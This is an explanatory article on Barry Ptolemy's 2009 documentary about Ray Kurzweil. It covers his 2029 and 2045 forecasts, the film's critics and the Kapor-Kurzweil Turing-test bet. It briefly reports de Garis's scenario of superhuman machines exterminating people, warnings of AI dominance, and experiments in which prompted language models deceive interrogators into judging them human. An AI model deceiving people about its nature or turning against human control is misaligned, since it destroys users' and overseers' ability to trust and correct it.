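# Transcendent Man (2009): Ray Kurzweil's filmed forecasts, their critics and what has happened since

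## What did Kurzweil forecast in the film, and how did he reach his dates?

*Transcendent Man* is a 2009 documentary by the American director Barry Ptolemy about the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil. In it, Kurzweil forecasts that machines will match human intelligence by 2029 and that people will merge with them, escaping ageing, disease and eventually death. He calls the culmination of this process the Singularity. Outside the film he dates it to 2045, by which time he expects merging with machines to have multiplied human intelligence many times over. The ideas come from his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005).

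### The inventor and the film

Ptolemy introduces Kurzweil through a montage of television clips. In the transcript on the official site of *Transcendent Man*, presenters credit him with 24 patents, the flatbed scanner, a reading machine for the blind and a keyboard synthesizer. They also say he predicted the fall of the Soviet Union, the rise of the internet and the year a computer would beat a chess champion. One presenter says Bill Gates called him the best in the world at predicting the future. The clips give viewers much of their reason to take his new forecasts seriously, though the accuracy of the old ones is disputed.

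Kurzweil explained in the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009) that his inventions all grew out of pattern recognition. His first big commercial project was software that recognised printed letters in any typeface. He found a use for it when a blind man sitting next to him on a plane said that ordinary print was the only real obstacle in his life. The musician Stevie Wonder took home the first reading machine in 1976. In 1982 Wonder complained to Kurzweil that electronic instruments sounded thin, and by 1984 their company had a synthesizer that could imitate a grand piano.

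Barry and Felicia Ptolemy, who produced the film, read *The Singularity Is Near* in 2006 and approached Kurzweil soon afterwards. In *Transcending the Status Quo with Transcendent Man*, Felicia Ptolemy describes two years of filming in more than 25 cities and interviews with over 70 people besides Kurzweil. He had no creative input. By her account, he first saw the film two weeks before its premiere at the Tribeca Film Festival in April 2009, too late to change it.

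The financial crisis had deterred distributors, so the Ptolemys eventually released the film themselves. They took it on tour from February 2011, with Kurzweil answering questions after the screenings, then released it as a paid download on 1 March and on DVD in May. The film seems to have changed little in the meantime. IDFA's *Transcendent Man* (2009), the Amsterdam documentary festival's page for its November 2009 screening, lists a running time of 84 minutes, as does Apple TV's *Transcendent Man* for the 2011 release. If Ptolemy trimmed the film after Tribeca, he probably did so before the tour.

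### The dated claims

The official site reproduces only a few segments word for word. The fullest record of the rest is Brooke Yu's *Transcript* (2015), which Yu typed while captioning the film for a university class in April 2013. It is condensed and contains mishearings, so the table paraphrases it. Kurzweil's clearest statement about 2045 comes from a 2011 radio interview with Brooke Gladstone for WNYC Studios. Where a speaker gave only a number of years, the due date is that many years after 2009.

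| Speaker | Wording | Source | Due |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kurzweil | In "about twenty years" an AI "will be able to match human intelligence" | Film, official site of *Transcendent Man* | 2029 |
| Kurzweil | "In the next twenty-five years we will have nanobots" in body and brain | Film, official site of *Transcendent Man* | About 2034 |
| Television voice | "Computers will have consciousness in just twenty-five years" | Film, official site of *Transcendent Man* | About 2034, or a few years sooner if the clip is older |
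| Kurzweil | We will understand how the brain works in 20 years (paraphrase) | Film, Yu's *Transcript* | About 2029 |
| Kurzweil | Solar power will cost less than coal and oil in 5 years, and the world will move to it in 20 (paraphrase) | Film, Yu's *Transcript* | About 2014 and 2029 |
| Kurzweil | Life expectancy will start to recede ahead of us, for those who can hang on 15 more years (paraphrase) | Film, Yu's *Transcript* | About 2024 |
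| Kurzweil | By 2045 we will have multiplied the intelligence of "the human/machine civilization a billionfold" | Radio, WNYC Studios | 2045 |

A nanobot is a hypothetical robot the size of a blood cell that would work inside the body and brain. Kurzweil's date for nanobots is less firm than it appears in the table. In 2011 he told Gladstone that blood-cell-sized computers were still 25 years away, which would move the date to 2036.

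Kurzweil probably does not give the year 2045 in the film. It appears nowhere in Yu's *Transcript*, though a captioner could have missed it. The transcript's two mentions of 2040 come from other interviewees, the technology writer Kevin Kelly and the Christian broadcaster Chuck Missler. The official site defines the Singularity without a year, and Felicia Ptolemy places everything in the film "within the next thirty years". Kurzweil did use 2045 elsewhere, for instance in Big Think's *Ray Kurzweil Explains the Coming Singularity*, again with a billionfold gain. On the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Ray Kurzweil*, he kept 2045 but gave the gain as "many millions fold".

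The only firm year given in the film is 2029, and reviewers attached almost all of Kurzweil's forecasts to it. Voice of America's *Transcending Man* (2011) listed reprogrammed genes, devices in the brain, human-level computers and living forever, and dated them all to 2029. It also described the Singularity as the moment when machines think as well as people, which Kurzweil forecasts for 2029. He dates the Singularity itself to 2045. Michael Shermer's review of the film, *The Immortalist* (Skepticblog, 2011), said Kurzweil promised "the science and technology to live forever" by 2029. Reason's *Briefly Noted* made the opposite mistake and dated the point at which computers overtake people to 2045.

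Kurzweil described his timetable for defeating death to the Computer History Museum as three "bridges". In the first, people use present-day medicine and supplements to stay healthy until the second, biotechnology that can stop and reverse ageing. He expected that in about 15 years, around 2024, progress would add more than a year to a person's remaining life expectancy every year, a point others call longevity escape velocity. The third bridge is nanobots, followed by backups of the mind itself. He added that none of this was guaranteed. The timetable does not include 2029, so Shermer's date is wrong, but his broader complaint that prophets tend to place the great event within their own lifetimes does not depend on the date.

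### Where 2029 comes from

Kurzweil settled on 2029 before the book that inspired the film was published. In *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990), he predicted only that a machine would pass the Turing test "sometime between 2020 and 2070", according to Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia's entry on the book. In the test, a judge converses by text with a machine and with people and tries to tell which is the machine. He had chosen a year by April 2002, when he and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor published the terms of a bet on whether a machine would pass by 2029.

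That rules out *The Singularity Is Near*, which came out three years later. According to the publisher's biography of Kurzweil in *The Singularity is Nearer*, he first predicted human-level AI by 2029 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). Only the 1999 book is early enough, so it is the most likely origin of the date, which Kurzweil had stood by for about ten years by the premiere.

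### Thirty doublings

Kurzweil began forecasting because inventions fail when they arrive too early or too late. He collected data on how fast technology improves and drew from it what he calls the law of accelerating returns, which holds that information technologies improve exponentially because each generation of tools helps to build the next. His favourite measure is price-performance, the amount of computation that a fixed sum of money buys.

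Kurzweil sees Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, as only the latest stage of a longer exponential trend in computing. He counts four earlier technologies in that trend (electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors) and argues that a new one takes over whenever the old one reaches its limits. In 2009 he expected flat chips to reach theirs around 2020 and three-dimensional molecular circuits to follow.

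Kurzweil explains exponential growth by counting. Thirty steps of one (one, two, three) reach 30, while thirty doublings (two, four, eight) reach about a billion. He argues that people intuitively expect linear growth, so even scientists underestimate how much can change in twenty years.

He then applies this factor of a billion to computers. As a student at MIT in the 1960s, he shared a machine that cost tens of millions of dollars and took up half a building. He told VOA that the computer he carried in 2011 was "a million times cheaper, and a thousand times more powerful", a billionfold gain in price-performance. He forecast that "we'll do that again in the next 25 years."

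A billionfold gain takes thirty doublings, and 25 years is 300 months, so price-performance has to double every ten months. Kurzweil usually quoted a slower rate. He told the Computer History Museum that the doubling time was 11 months, and told WNYC Studios that it was basically a year. Small differences compound:

| Doubling time | Doublings in 25 years | Total gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 months | 30 | About 1 billion |
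| 11 months | 27.3 | About 160 million |
| 12 months | 25 | About 34 million |
| 18 months | 16.7 | About 100,000 |

The slowest of these rates is John Rennie's figure for Moore's law in *The Immortal Ambitions of Ray Kurzweil*, his 2011 review of the film for Scientific American.

Kurzweil holds that the doubling time is shrinking, from three years in 1900 to two in 1950, one in 2000 and 11 months in 2009. If it fell to about nine months by 2034, the average would be about ten months, short enough for a billionfold gain by then. The forecast therefore depends on more than steady exponential growth. The first billionfold gain took roughly forty years, a doubling every 16 months or so, and "again" means repeating it in a little over half the time.

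### From cheap computation to the Singularity

Cheap computation is only the first step in Kurzweil's argument. In the Computer History Museum interview, he estimated the brain's capacity at about 10¹⁶ calculations per second and expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power by 2019. He considered this step fairly uncontroversial.

Software is the harder part, and his plan was to copy the brain. He said the resolution of brain scans was doubling every year and researchers had already modelled about 20 brain regions, including parts of the auditory and visual cortex. On that trend, they would have models of the whole brain by 2029. Engineers could then reproduce its methods on hardware far more powerful than the job required. This is the weakest step in his argument. A sharper scan doesn't by itself explain what it shows, and *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a reconstruction of the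 book's argument by the research group AI Impacts, points out that Kurzweil never measures software progress in years. He shows that it is fast, in some sense, but not that the software will be ready when the hardware is.

Kurzweil expects a machine that matches human intelligence to surpass it almost immediately, because it would combine human pattern recognition with things computers already do better, such as remembering billions of facts exactly and copying a skill to another machine in moments.

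The next step, merging with machines, depends on computers becoming smaller as well as cheaper. Some patients with Parkinson's disease already had a pea-sized computer in the brain, and Kurzweil expected such devices to become 100,000 times smaller in 25 years, small enough to enter the brain through its capillaries. By his own figures, they would still be too large. He said that devices shrink a hundredfold in volume per decade, and an object with 100,000 times less volume is only about 46 times narrower. A pea-sized implant would then be about 0.15 millimetres across, around twenty times the width of a red blood cell. At the same rate, it would take roughly another two decades to become small enough.

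If the nanobots did arrive, they would link neurons to computers outside the skull. Kurzweil argues that the biological part of a person's intelligence would then stay as it is while the machine part kept doubling, until the machine part did nearly all the thinking. "That's basically what we mean by the singularity", he told Gladstone.

The year 2045 comes from a separate calculation in the 2005 book, which AI Impacts sets out. Kurzweil puts the combined capacity of all living human brains at 10²⁶ calculations per second and assumes that by about 2030 the world will spend $10¹² a year on computation. He projects that in the early 2030s $1,000 will buy at least 10¹⁷ calculations per second, so a year's spending will buy at least 10⁹ × 10¹⁷ = 10²⁶, matching all human brains. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶, and a year's spending will buy 10³⁵, a billion times the capacity of all human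 brains.

This requires much faster growth than Kurzweil claims in the film. He allows that output in the early 2030s could be as high as 10²⁹. Even from that level, reaching 10³⁵ by 2045 would take about twenty doublings in some 13 years, or one every eight months. Starting from 10²⁶, it would take thirty doublings, or one every five months.

Kurzweil's choice of 2045 also depends on his judgment of how much change counts as the Singularity. By his numbers, the machines built in a single year would match all human brainpower more than a decade earlier, but he does not call that the Singularity because he does not think the change would be profound enough yet. AI Impacts could not see why the threshold should be a billion times human brainpower, when the events of the early 2030s would already be disruptive by any ordinary standard.

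## What did the critics object, and how have their objections fared?

The critics in *Transcendent Man* mostly don't dispute Kurzweil's arithmetic. Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of Wired magazine, accepts the growth curves but doubts that technology will defeat death in time to save Kurzweil. Hugo de Garis, an AI researcher, expects the machines Kurzweil forecasts to arrive and people to fight a war over them. Neil Gershenfeld of MIT and William Hurlbut of Stanford question how Kurzweil draws such large conclusions about human life from trends in technology. Progress in AI since 2009 has barely weakened Kelly's objection, but it has somewhat weakened Gershenfeld's and made the early stages of de Garis's forecast seem much less eccentric.

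### Defeating death

Kelly criticizes Kurzweil's hope of escaping death and recreating his father, Fredric, a composer who died of heart disease at 58. Kurzweil keeps his father's papers and music in storage. Rennie writes in Scientific American that the plan is for future technology to combine them with DNA from the grave and the memories of people who knew Fredric to make a replica. Kelly asks on camera what it will mean if, in forty years, "Ray dies and doesn't have his father back". He answers, in remarks Shermer quotes on Skepticblog, that the precursors of the necessary technologies "simply are not here". Kelly calls Kurzweil "a modern day prophet…that's wrong".

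Kelly argued in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, a 2006 essay on his blog, The Technium, that even a superhuman AI would not guarantee immortality. He reasoned that a self might not move easily from a brain to a machine, people might dislike their engineered bodies, and intelligence alone might not overcome death quickly.

He also pointed out that an exponential curve looks the same from anywhere along it, so the take-off always seems about to happen. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, agreed that the growth is smooth but denied that this makes the idea empty. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, doubled from 10,000 nodes to 20,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. A later doubling from 10 million to 20 million looked identical on the graph but mattered far more. Kurzweil's argument is the stronger one here, but he did not respond to Kelly's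 doubts about immortality.

Kelly developed those doubts in 2017, in The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*. He used "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds progress back. No mind, however powerful, could work out how cells age by reading the existing literature, because the necessary data don't exist yet. Collecting them requires experiments on living things, which take time. A machine can prove a theorem by computation alone, but finding out whether a drug adds thirty years to human life requires a very long trial, unless researchers discover a reliable early sign of success.

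Kelly's remarks about AI itself have held up less well. In the same essay he called "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept, because intelligence has many dimensions, and he found no evidence that AI's performance was growing exponentially. Kurzweil wrote to him that AI improves level by level, with each new level requiring exponentially more computation and more complex algorithms. He added, "my 2029 date continues to look comfortable to me". Kelly thought this kind of progress was almost the opposite of an intelligence explosion.

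In March 2026 Kelly wrote on The Technium that the "book-smartness" of language models "greatly exceeds the capabilities of humans". He thought something like human intelligence would also need a sense of the physical world, and continuous memory and learning. He reread his 1994 book *Out of Control* the same year and wrote that deep learning, the method behind these models, had "worked much better than anyone predicted" (quoted in Boing Boing's *Kevin Kelly rereads his big weird book from 1994*).

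On 31 July, in a list of links on The Technium (2026), he went further and called the roboticist Hans Moravec's 40-year-old forecast of artificial general intelligence in 2028 "correct". He made the remark in passing and well before 2028, so it is weak evidence of a considered view. In *Swarm Intelligence*, a Technium essay of 12 October, he still expected a vast network of interacting AIs rather than "one huge AI in the sky".

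As of December 2026, no treatment stops or reverses human ageing, so Kurzweil does not yet have a way to avoid dying of old age. The closest anyone has come to recreating his father, Fredric, is a chatbot that draws on Fredric's writings, which Kurzweil's daughter Amy describes in her graphic memoir *Artificial* (2023). Kelly's forty years run until about 2049, so Kelly may yet be wrong, but most of the precursors he was looking for are still missing.

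### Prophets and their lifetimes

Kelly also distrusts forecasts of technology that would save the forecaster's own life. In 1993 Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, collected public predictions of when people would be able to download their minds into computers. According to her colleague Rodney Brooks, she found that each predicted date matched the year the predictor would turn 70.

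Maes did not keep the data, so Kelly collected his own in 2007 for *The Maes-Garreau Point*, published in The Technium. He named the point after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau, and defined it as the latest date a prediction can come true while the person making it is still alive. According to his "law", most of the favourable predictions about future technology fall within that limit.

His own figures support it only weakly. Only half of the forecasters he found expected the Singularity within their lifetimes, even assuming they would live to 100. On that assumption, Kurzweil's date of 2045 falls within his lifetime, since he was born in 1948 and would be 97. Kurzweil's rough date for longevity escape velocity, 2024, fits better, because he turned 76 that year, about the average life expectancy of an American man.

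Shermer reasons similarly on Skepticblog. He starts from what he calls the Copernican Principle, that we are not special, and concludes that the biggest event in history is unlikely to happen in our lifetimes. He compares Kurzweil with Chuck Missler, the Christian broadcaster in the film, who expects the present generation to see Armageddon. The principle is a fair reason to start out sceptical, but it isn't evidence about any particular technology, and good evidence about one could outweigh it.

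Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tested the pattern on forecasts of human-level AI. Their database had 257 predictions, 95 of them with timelines, and they could estimate the forecaster's lifespan for 55. Only 12 of those (22 percent) put human-level AI within five years of the forecaster's expected death, so forecasters don't generally place it right at the end of their lives. This count doesn't test Kelly's looser law, which allows any date within the forecaster's lifetime.

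AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* describes another test, on a later version of the same data. If forecasters were hoping that AI would save them from death, older ones should predict a shorter wait for it. The correlation between age and predicted wait was −0.017, which is practically zero. But these were forecasts of human-level AI, which doesn't by itself save anyone from death. AI Impacts thinks the pattern could still hold for forecasts of mind uploading or the Singularity, which might save people. The tests therefore give little reason to suspect wishful thinking behind dates like 2029, but they don't settle whether it affects forecasts of immortality, which was Kelly's real concern.

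Armstrong and Sotala found weak evidence for a different bias, toward dates near enough to seem important but too distant to be proved wrong soon. Of 62 expert predictions, 21 placed AI between 16 and 25 years away. Kurzweil's date was 20 years away when the film premiered, but he had probably held it since 1999, when it was 30 years away, and he has not postponed it.

### A war over building the machines

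De Garis's 2008 paper *The Artilect War* predicts a war over "artilects", his word for artificial intellects far beyond the human level. He was directing an artificial-brain project at Xiamen University in China when he wrote it, and he is even more confident about the machines than Kurzweil is.

De Garis's argument begins with hardware. He extrapolates Moore's law to about 2020, when he expects a single atom to store one bit. A handheld object would then hold some 10²⁴ bits. If each atom could switch in a femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds), the object would process roughly 10⁴⁰ bits per second. He estimates that the human brain processes 10¹⁶ bits per second, based on 10¹¹ neurons with 10⁴ connections each, signalling at up to 10 bits per second. On these figures, a handheld artilect would be a trillion trillion times faster than a brain.

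De Garis got the date wrong. IBM researchers stored a bit on a single atom in 2017, but only in a laboratory. The largest drives today hold about 10¹⁵ bits, around a billion times fewer than the handheld object he predicted. The error doesn't undermine his political argument, which requires only that machines be clearly smarter than people. Raw speed is a poor guide to intelligence, and de Garis himself says the best supercomputers of 2008 were close to the brain's processing rate but nowhere near its intelligence.

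Once artilects seem possible, he expects people to divide over whether to build them. Cosmists want to, partly out of curiosity and an almost religious awe. Industry and the armed forces also push for building them, because neither China nor the United States can risk letting the other get ahead. Terrans want to stop, since artilects might come to see people as pests and wipe them out. Cyborgs hope to become artilects by adding components to their brains. Some of them think this would avoid the conflict, but Terrans see little difference between an advanced Cyborg and an artilect.

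De Garis expects war because Terrans can win only while the artilects and Cyborgs are still weak. This gives Terrans a reason to strike first, and Cosmists can follow the same reasoning and arm themselves. He foresees assassinations of company heads, sabotage of robot factories, a Terran coup in a future global government and, late in the century, a war that kills billions.

The logic of the first strike is coherent, but the death toll is little more than an extrapolation. By his figures, the Napoleonic Wars killed 1 million people, the First World War 20 million and the Second 50 to 100 million. He extends that trend into the future, though no war since 1945 has followed it.

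De Garis also cites votes at his talks on whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk that they might destroy it. His audiences usually split somewhere between 60–40 and 40–60. People who come to hear about artilects are not a representative sample of the public, and voting no does not show that someone would kill to prevent artilects. De Garis adds that most people, himself included, feel both awe and horror at the prospect, which is hard to reconcile with two camps trying to exterminate each other.

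Kurzweil replies that such a war would be like the US fighting the Amish. He assumes that nearly everyone will have merged with the technology, and that the small minority who refused will have nothing comparable to fight with. He still expects the merger, and The New Republic's *The Prophet* quotes a passage from his 2024 book in which he keeps to 2045.

The comparison fails if powerful machines come before the merger, and so far they have. Over a billion people use AI in 2026, while brain implants remain rare medical devices, so the technology's supporters don't have enhanced minds to use against its opponents. The Amish are also a poor model for the Terrans, because they don't believe their neighbours' technology might exterminate them and so have no reason to stop others from using it. De Garis had also considered gradual merging, and thought that seeing more and more Cyborgs would make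 the Terrans attack sooner.

Two other interviewees, the cyberneticist Kevin Warwick and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, also warn that machines smarter than people could be dangerous. Warwick had argued in *March of the Machines* (1997) that such machines might dominate humanity. In 2002 he had surgeons connect electrodes to a nerve in his arm, a response close to the Cyborgs'. Goertzel was trying to build human-level AI. In 2012 he discussed a global "AI nanny", a system somewhat smarter than people that would hold back the Singularity until they understood it better.

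### The politics of 2026

According to Danaylov's *Hugo de Garis on AI* (2012), de Garis expected "species dominance", his name for the dispute over building artilects, to be a mainstream issue by 2014. He was about a decade early. In his 2008 paper, he expected the public to ask questions such as "Should humanity place an upper limit on robot and artificial brain intelligence?"

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed something very similar. As The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they want AI companies to agree on how far their systems may exceed human ability. The limits would move over time, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. On the same day, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned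 that it might soon improve itself without human direction. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, to ask the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

De Garis was right that governments would take up the question, and that it would concern whether humans stay in control as well as jobs or privacy. He also saw that commercial and military competition would make it hard for anyone to stop alone, which is why these proposals call for agreements between companies or countries.

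De Garis's camps are harder to find. The people asking for limits include the people building the machines, and Altman and Brockman say they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. In de Garis's terms, they are Cosmists who share the Terrans' insistence on human control. The proposals also concern pace, safeguards and oversight, whereas his Cosmists and Terrans fight over whether to build at all. Cyborgs have no visible part in the argument, and the global government that his Terrans would seize does not exist. None of this refutes a forecast about the second half of the century, but so far the politics have been closer to the ambivalence he noticed in his audiences than to a war between two camps.

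### Agreed steps and disputed conclusions

Gershenfeld, who directs MIT's Center for Bits and Atoms, is less clearly an opponent. He says Kurzweil takes steps and principles of extrapolation that everybody accepts and shows that they lead to "things that nobody agrees on". In the version Rennie quotes in Scientific American, people disagree because the conclusions "just seem crazy".

As it stands, this objection is more a puzzle than a refutation. If every step is sound, the conclusion follows, however odd it seems. The conclusion could still be wrong because small doubts add up. Ten independent steps that are each 90 percent likely have only about a 35 percent chance of all being right. The argument could also include a step that nobody agreed to.

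Armstrong and Sotala distinguish progress by "grind", which comes fairly predictably from money and hard work, from progress by insight, which is very hard to date. Their model of grind is Moore's law. An argument from faster computers to human-level AI works only if no new insight is needed, and they found that forecasters often skipped that step. They give Kurzweil some credit as one of the few who broke the problem down or made interim predictions that others could check. Their example of a problem that needs insight was the Riemann hypothesis, which they thought was probably not close to a solution. AI helped to settle it in November 2026, which supports their view that insight is hard to date and shows that machines can now supply some of it.

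In the film, Kurzweil answers doubters by saying that people feel "threatened" by his ideas but will accept the changes as they arrive one by one. Rennie finds this patronising because it leaves no room for a well-informed critic who is right. On AI, though, Kurzweil's prediction has partly come true. The heads of AI companies and a British prime minister now discuss machines that exceed human ability as a practical problem. Gershenfeld's remark that "nobody" agrees with Kurzweil's conclusions no longer holds for such machines, but it is much closer to the truth for the resurrection of Kurzweil's father, Fredric.

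Hurlbut, a neuroscientist and self-described practising Christian, objects on biological as well as religious grounds. He says that "Death is conquered spiritually". No medical advance could refute that, because a person who never aged might still need what Hurlbut means by salvation. On Skepticblog, Shermer quotes Kurzweil as saying it is "not accidental" that technology pursues long-standing religious goals, such as eternal life and bringing back the dead.

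The biological case is easier to test, and Rennie makes it in more detail than any critic he quotes from the film. He writes that many biologists reject Kurzweil's claim that evolution shows the same exponential change as technology. He also objects that Kurzweil calls genes "software" without addressing the metaphor's problems, and that the science behind Kurzweil's supplements sometimes depends on a selective reading of the research. Kurt Cobb, in Resilience's *Kurzweil* (2011), adds that ecologists have good reason to fear exponential growth, and that Kurzweil ignores the limits on how fast people can mine materials and build factories. Progress in software does least to answer these criticisms, because they concern bodies and physical industry.

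### A film on Kurzweil's side

Rennie's main complaint is that Ptolemy never shows anyone arguing with Kurzweil directly, so viewers can't tell who has the better case. The closest the film comes is when a caller to a broadcast labels Kurzweil a crackpot, and the camera then lingers on his sad face. When an audience member in New York asked why the insult had hurt, Kurzweil answered, "The film didn't show my actual reaction". Ptolemy, who was on stage with him, did not comment.

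The Ptolemys say they gave Kurzweil no creative input, which answers any suspicion that he controlled the film but not the charge that they were already convinced. Barry Ptolemy told audiences he thought *The Singularity Is Near* was one of the most profound books ever written. He also had existing debates to draw on. Kurzweil and Kelly had debated in print in 2006, and de Garis mentions a BBC programme, *Human V2.0*, in which he and Kurzweil discuss whether artilects would be good for humanity.

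In *Film review*, written for Variety, Barker (2009) called the documentary "well-made" and "insightful" but wished it weren't "so transparently on [Kurzweil's] side". Shermer also praised the craft and found the film a sad portrait of a man tormented by his father's early death.

The investor David Cowan, who saw the film at a screening at the invitation of Kurzweil's son Ethan, thought it "brilliant". His review for MIT Technology Review shows how the choice of critics could help Kurzweil. Cowan at first found Hurlbut and de Garis much more grounded than Kurzweil, but he began to wonder who the madman was when de Garis talked about world war and Hurlbut about his faith. He also took de Garis to be predicting a war over robots' rights, but in the paper humans fight each other over whether to build the machines.

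None of the critics these reviewers quote says that machines will fail to match human intelligence by 2029. Kelly and Hurlbut talk about death, de Garis expects such machines to be built, and Gershenfeld names no date. Mitchell Kapor challenged the date most directly, by betting against it seven years before the film.

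## Is AI on course to match human intelligence by 2029?

AI seems to be on course to match humans in text conversation by 2029, and it can already pass for human in short chats. It is much less certain to match human intelligence in all areas by then, though the date no longer looks eccentric. Kapor and Kurzweil bet on a precise version of the easier question, whether AI can match humans in text conversation.

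### The terms of the bet

Kapor and Kurzweil (2002), in *Bet 1*, staked $20,000 on Kapor's prediction that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. The money goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does. The Long Now Foundation, a body that promotes long-term thinking, administers the bet. Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, set out the rules:

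1. A committee of three runs the test. Kurzweil and Kapor each sit on it or name someone, and those two members choose a third who takes a middle position.
2. The committee picks three judges and three human participants whom the judges don't know.
3. Each judge interviews the computer and the three people by text message, for two hours each. That makes 24 hours of interviews. All four candidates may invent their life stories.
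4. Each judge labels every candidate human or machine. The computer has to convince at least two of the three judges that it is human.
5. Each judge also ranks the candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). The computer's median rank has to equal or beat the median ranks of at least two of the three people.

The computer must meet both of the last two conditions. If its median rank is 3, for example, at least two of the people must have medians of 3 or lower. Even a perfect imitation could fail the ranking by bad luck, because judges who couldn't tell the candidates apart would rank them at random. A full session has at least three such trials, and the rules don't specify how many the computer has to pass.

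The rules also don't require expert judges, though the committee could choose some. In 2011 Kurzweil told VOA that computers were already smarter than people at logic, but that passing the test also meant matching people's emotional intelligence, such as "being loving, being sexy".

Kapor (2002), in *Why I Think I Will Win*, argued that a computer without a body, senses or feelings could not talk convincingly about having them. His best argument was that people learn mainly from experience and never write most of what they learn down. Kurzweil expected machines to learn by reading scanned books, but Kapor thought a machine could read a whole library and still have gaps that a smart judge would find.

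In *Response to Mitchell Kapor's "Why I Think I Will Win"*, Kurzweil (2002) called this Kapor's most compelling argument. He answered that machines would have real or virtual bodies and would learn by interacting with people. He also thought a machine would have to be more intelligent than a person to pass the Turing test, because an invented life story is harder to defend under questioning than a real one.

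### An early date

Kurzweil's date was early for its time, but not absurd. Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel surveyed 21 people at a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), or human-level AI. The median respondent gave machines a 10 percent chance of passing the Turing test by 2020 and a 50 percent chance by 2040. Sandberg and Bostrom asked 35 people at a 2011 conference about human-level AI, and the median answers were 2028 for a 10 percent chance and 2050 for a 50 percent chance. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked 170 people when machines would do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, and the median answers were 2022 for a 10 percent chance and 2040 for a 50 percent chance.

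In all three surveys, the typical respondent thought AI could match human intelligence by 2029 but probably wouldn't. Most respondents had attended conferences on the subject, which may have made them more optimistic than other researchers.

The latest large survey gives a later date than 2029, but for a harder target. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers a panel's answers from April and May 2026. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) reports that the median date for AGI was 2050. The panel defined AGI as a system that beats the top 10 percent of experts at 90 percent of non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the human cost. A machine could match an ordinary person at most things well before that.

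### Passing for human

The best-known early claim that a machine had passed the Turing test came in 2014. Kevin Warwick, one of the film's interviewees, announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had fooled a third of the judges at an event in London. It posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which excused its mistakes, and the chats lasted five minutes. The organisers took their pass mark of 30 percent from Turing's 1950 paper, but *Who are you?* (2026) points out that Turing's figure was a prediction about machines around the year 2000, not part of the test.

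Kurzweil posted a transcript of his own chat with Goostman instead of claiming victory, and complained of an "era of premature announcements" in a response reposted by Integral Options (2014). When the Long Now Foundation asked whether the test was rigorous enough to settle the bet, Kapor replied "Not at all", according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014).

Jones and Bergen (2025) provided much stronger evidence in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. Each interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a machine side by side for up to five minutes, then chose which was human. They ran 1,023 games with 126 students and 158 paid online participants. Some models received only background information and a basic instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others also received a "persona" prompt, which told them to act like an introverted young person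 who uses slang and knows internet culture.

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) added a 15-minute version of the test with 205 new participants. The table shows how often interrogators picked the machine as the human. Guessing would give 50 percent.

| System | Persona prompt | Students, 5 min | Online, 5 min | Online, 15 min |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
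| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 69% | 76% | – |
| GPT-5 | Yes | – | – | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Yes | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | No | 26% | 47% | – |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 28% | 42% | – |
| GPT-4o | No | 17% | 25% | – |
| ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot | – | 18% | 27% | 17% |

Jones and Bergen count a model as passing if interrogators do not pick out the human significantly more often than chance. Under this lenient rule, Llama passed among the students, who judged it to be the human 45 percent of the time. GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt would have passed a stricter test, since interrogators in both groups picked it as the human more often than they picked the real person.

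The results also count against Kapor's best argument, because asking about human experiences was one of the least effective ways to identify a machine. Jones and Bergen suggest this is because the models were trained on so much writing about experiences like being in love or feeling the wind on one's face. People may not be able to put everything they know into words, but they have written down enough for a machine to pass as human in a short chat.

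The bet's two-hour interviews might produce a different result. Interrogators in the longer experiment split 15 minutes between two conversations, so a judge in the bet would have about sixteen times as long with each candidate. Extra time seemed to help interrogators identify ELIZA, whose score among online participants fell from 27 to 17 percent. Interrogators were most accurate when they typed nonsense or tried to override the model's instructions. Few tried either, but a judge could spend two hours doing so. Jones and Bergen leave expert judges and tests of an hour or more to future work.

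In a Finnish experiment described in *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), judges gave 17 correct verdicts and 16 wrong ones, with 3 undecided, although the researchers had expected the language and culture to expose the model. Speech is harder to imitate: in *Human or Machine?* (2026), listeners judged real English speakers human 87 percent of the time, but judged no artificial system human more than 38 percent of the time. The bet uses only text, so poor speech wouldn't make Kurzweil lose.

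The bet is still open. The final session is due in 2029, and either man can call for an earlier one if he finds the money. Barnett (2020) posted the question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* on the forecasting site Metaculus, where forecasters put the chance at 85 percent in October 2025. A month later, *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version*, a page on the play-money prediction market Manifold, listed odds of only 52 and 55 percent on two similar questions. These odds are about a year old, and the gap between them is too wide for a month's news to explain.

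### Too clever or too honest to pass

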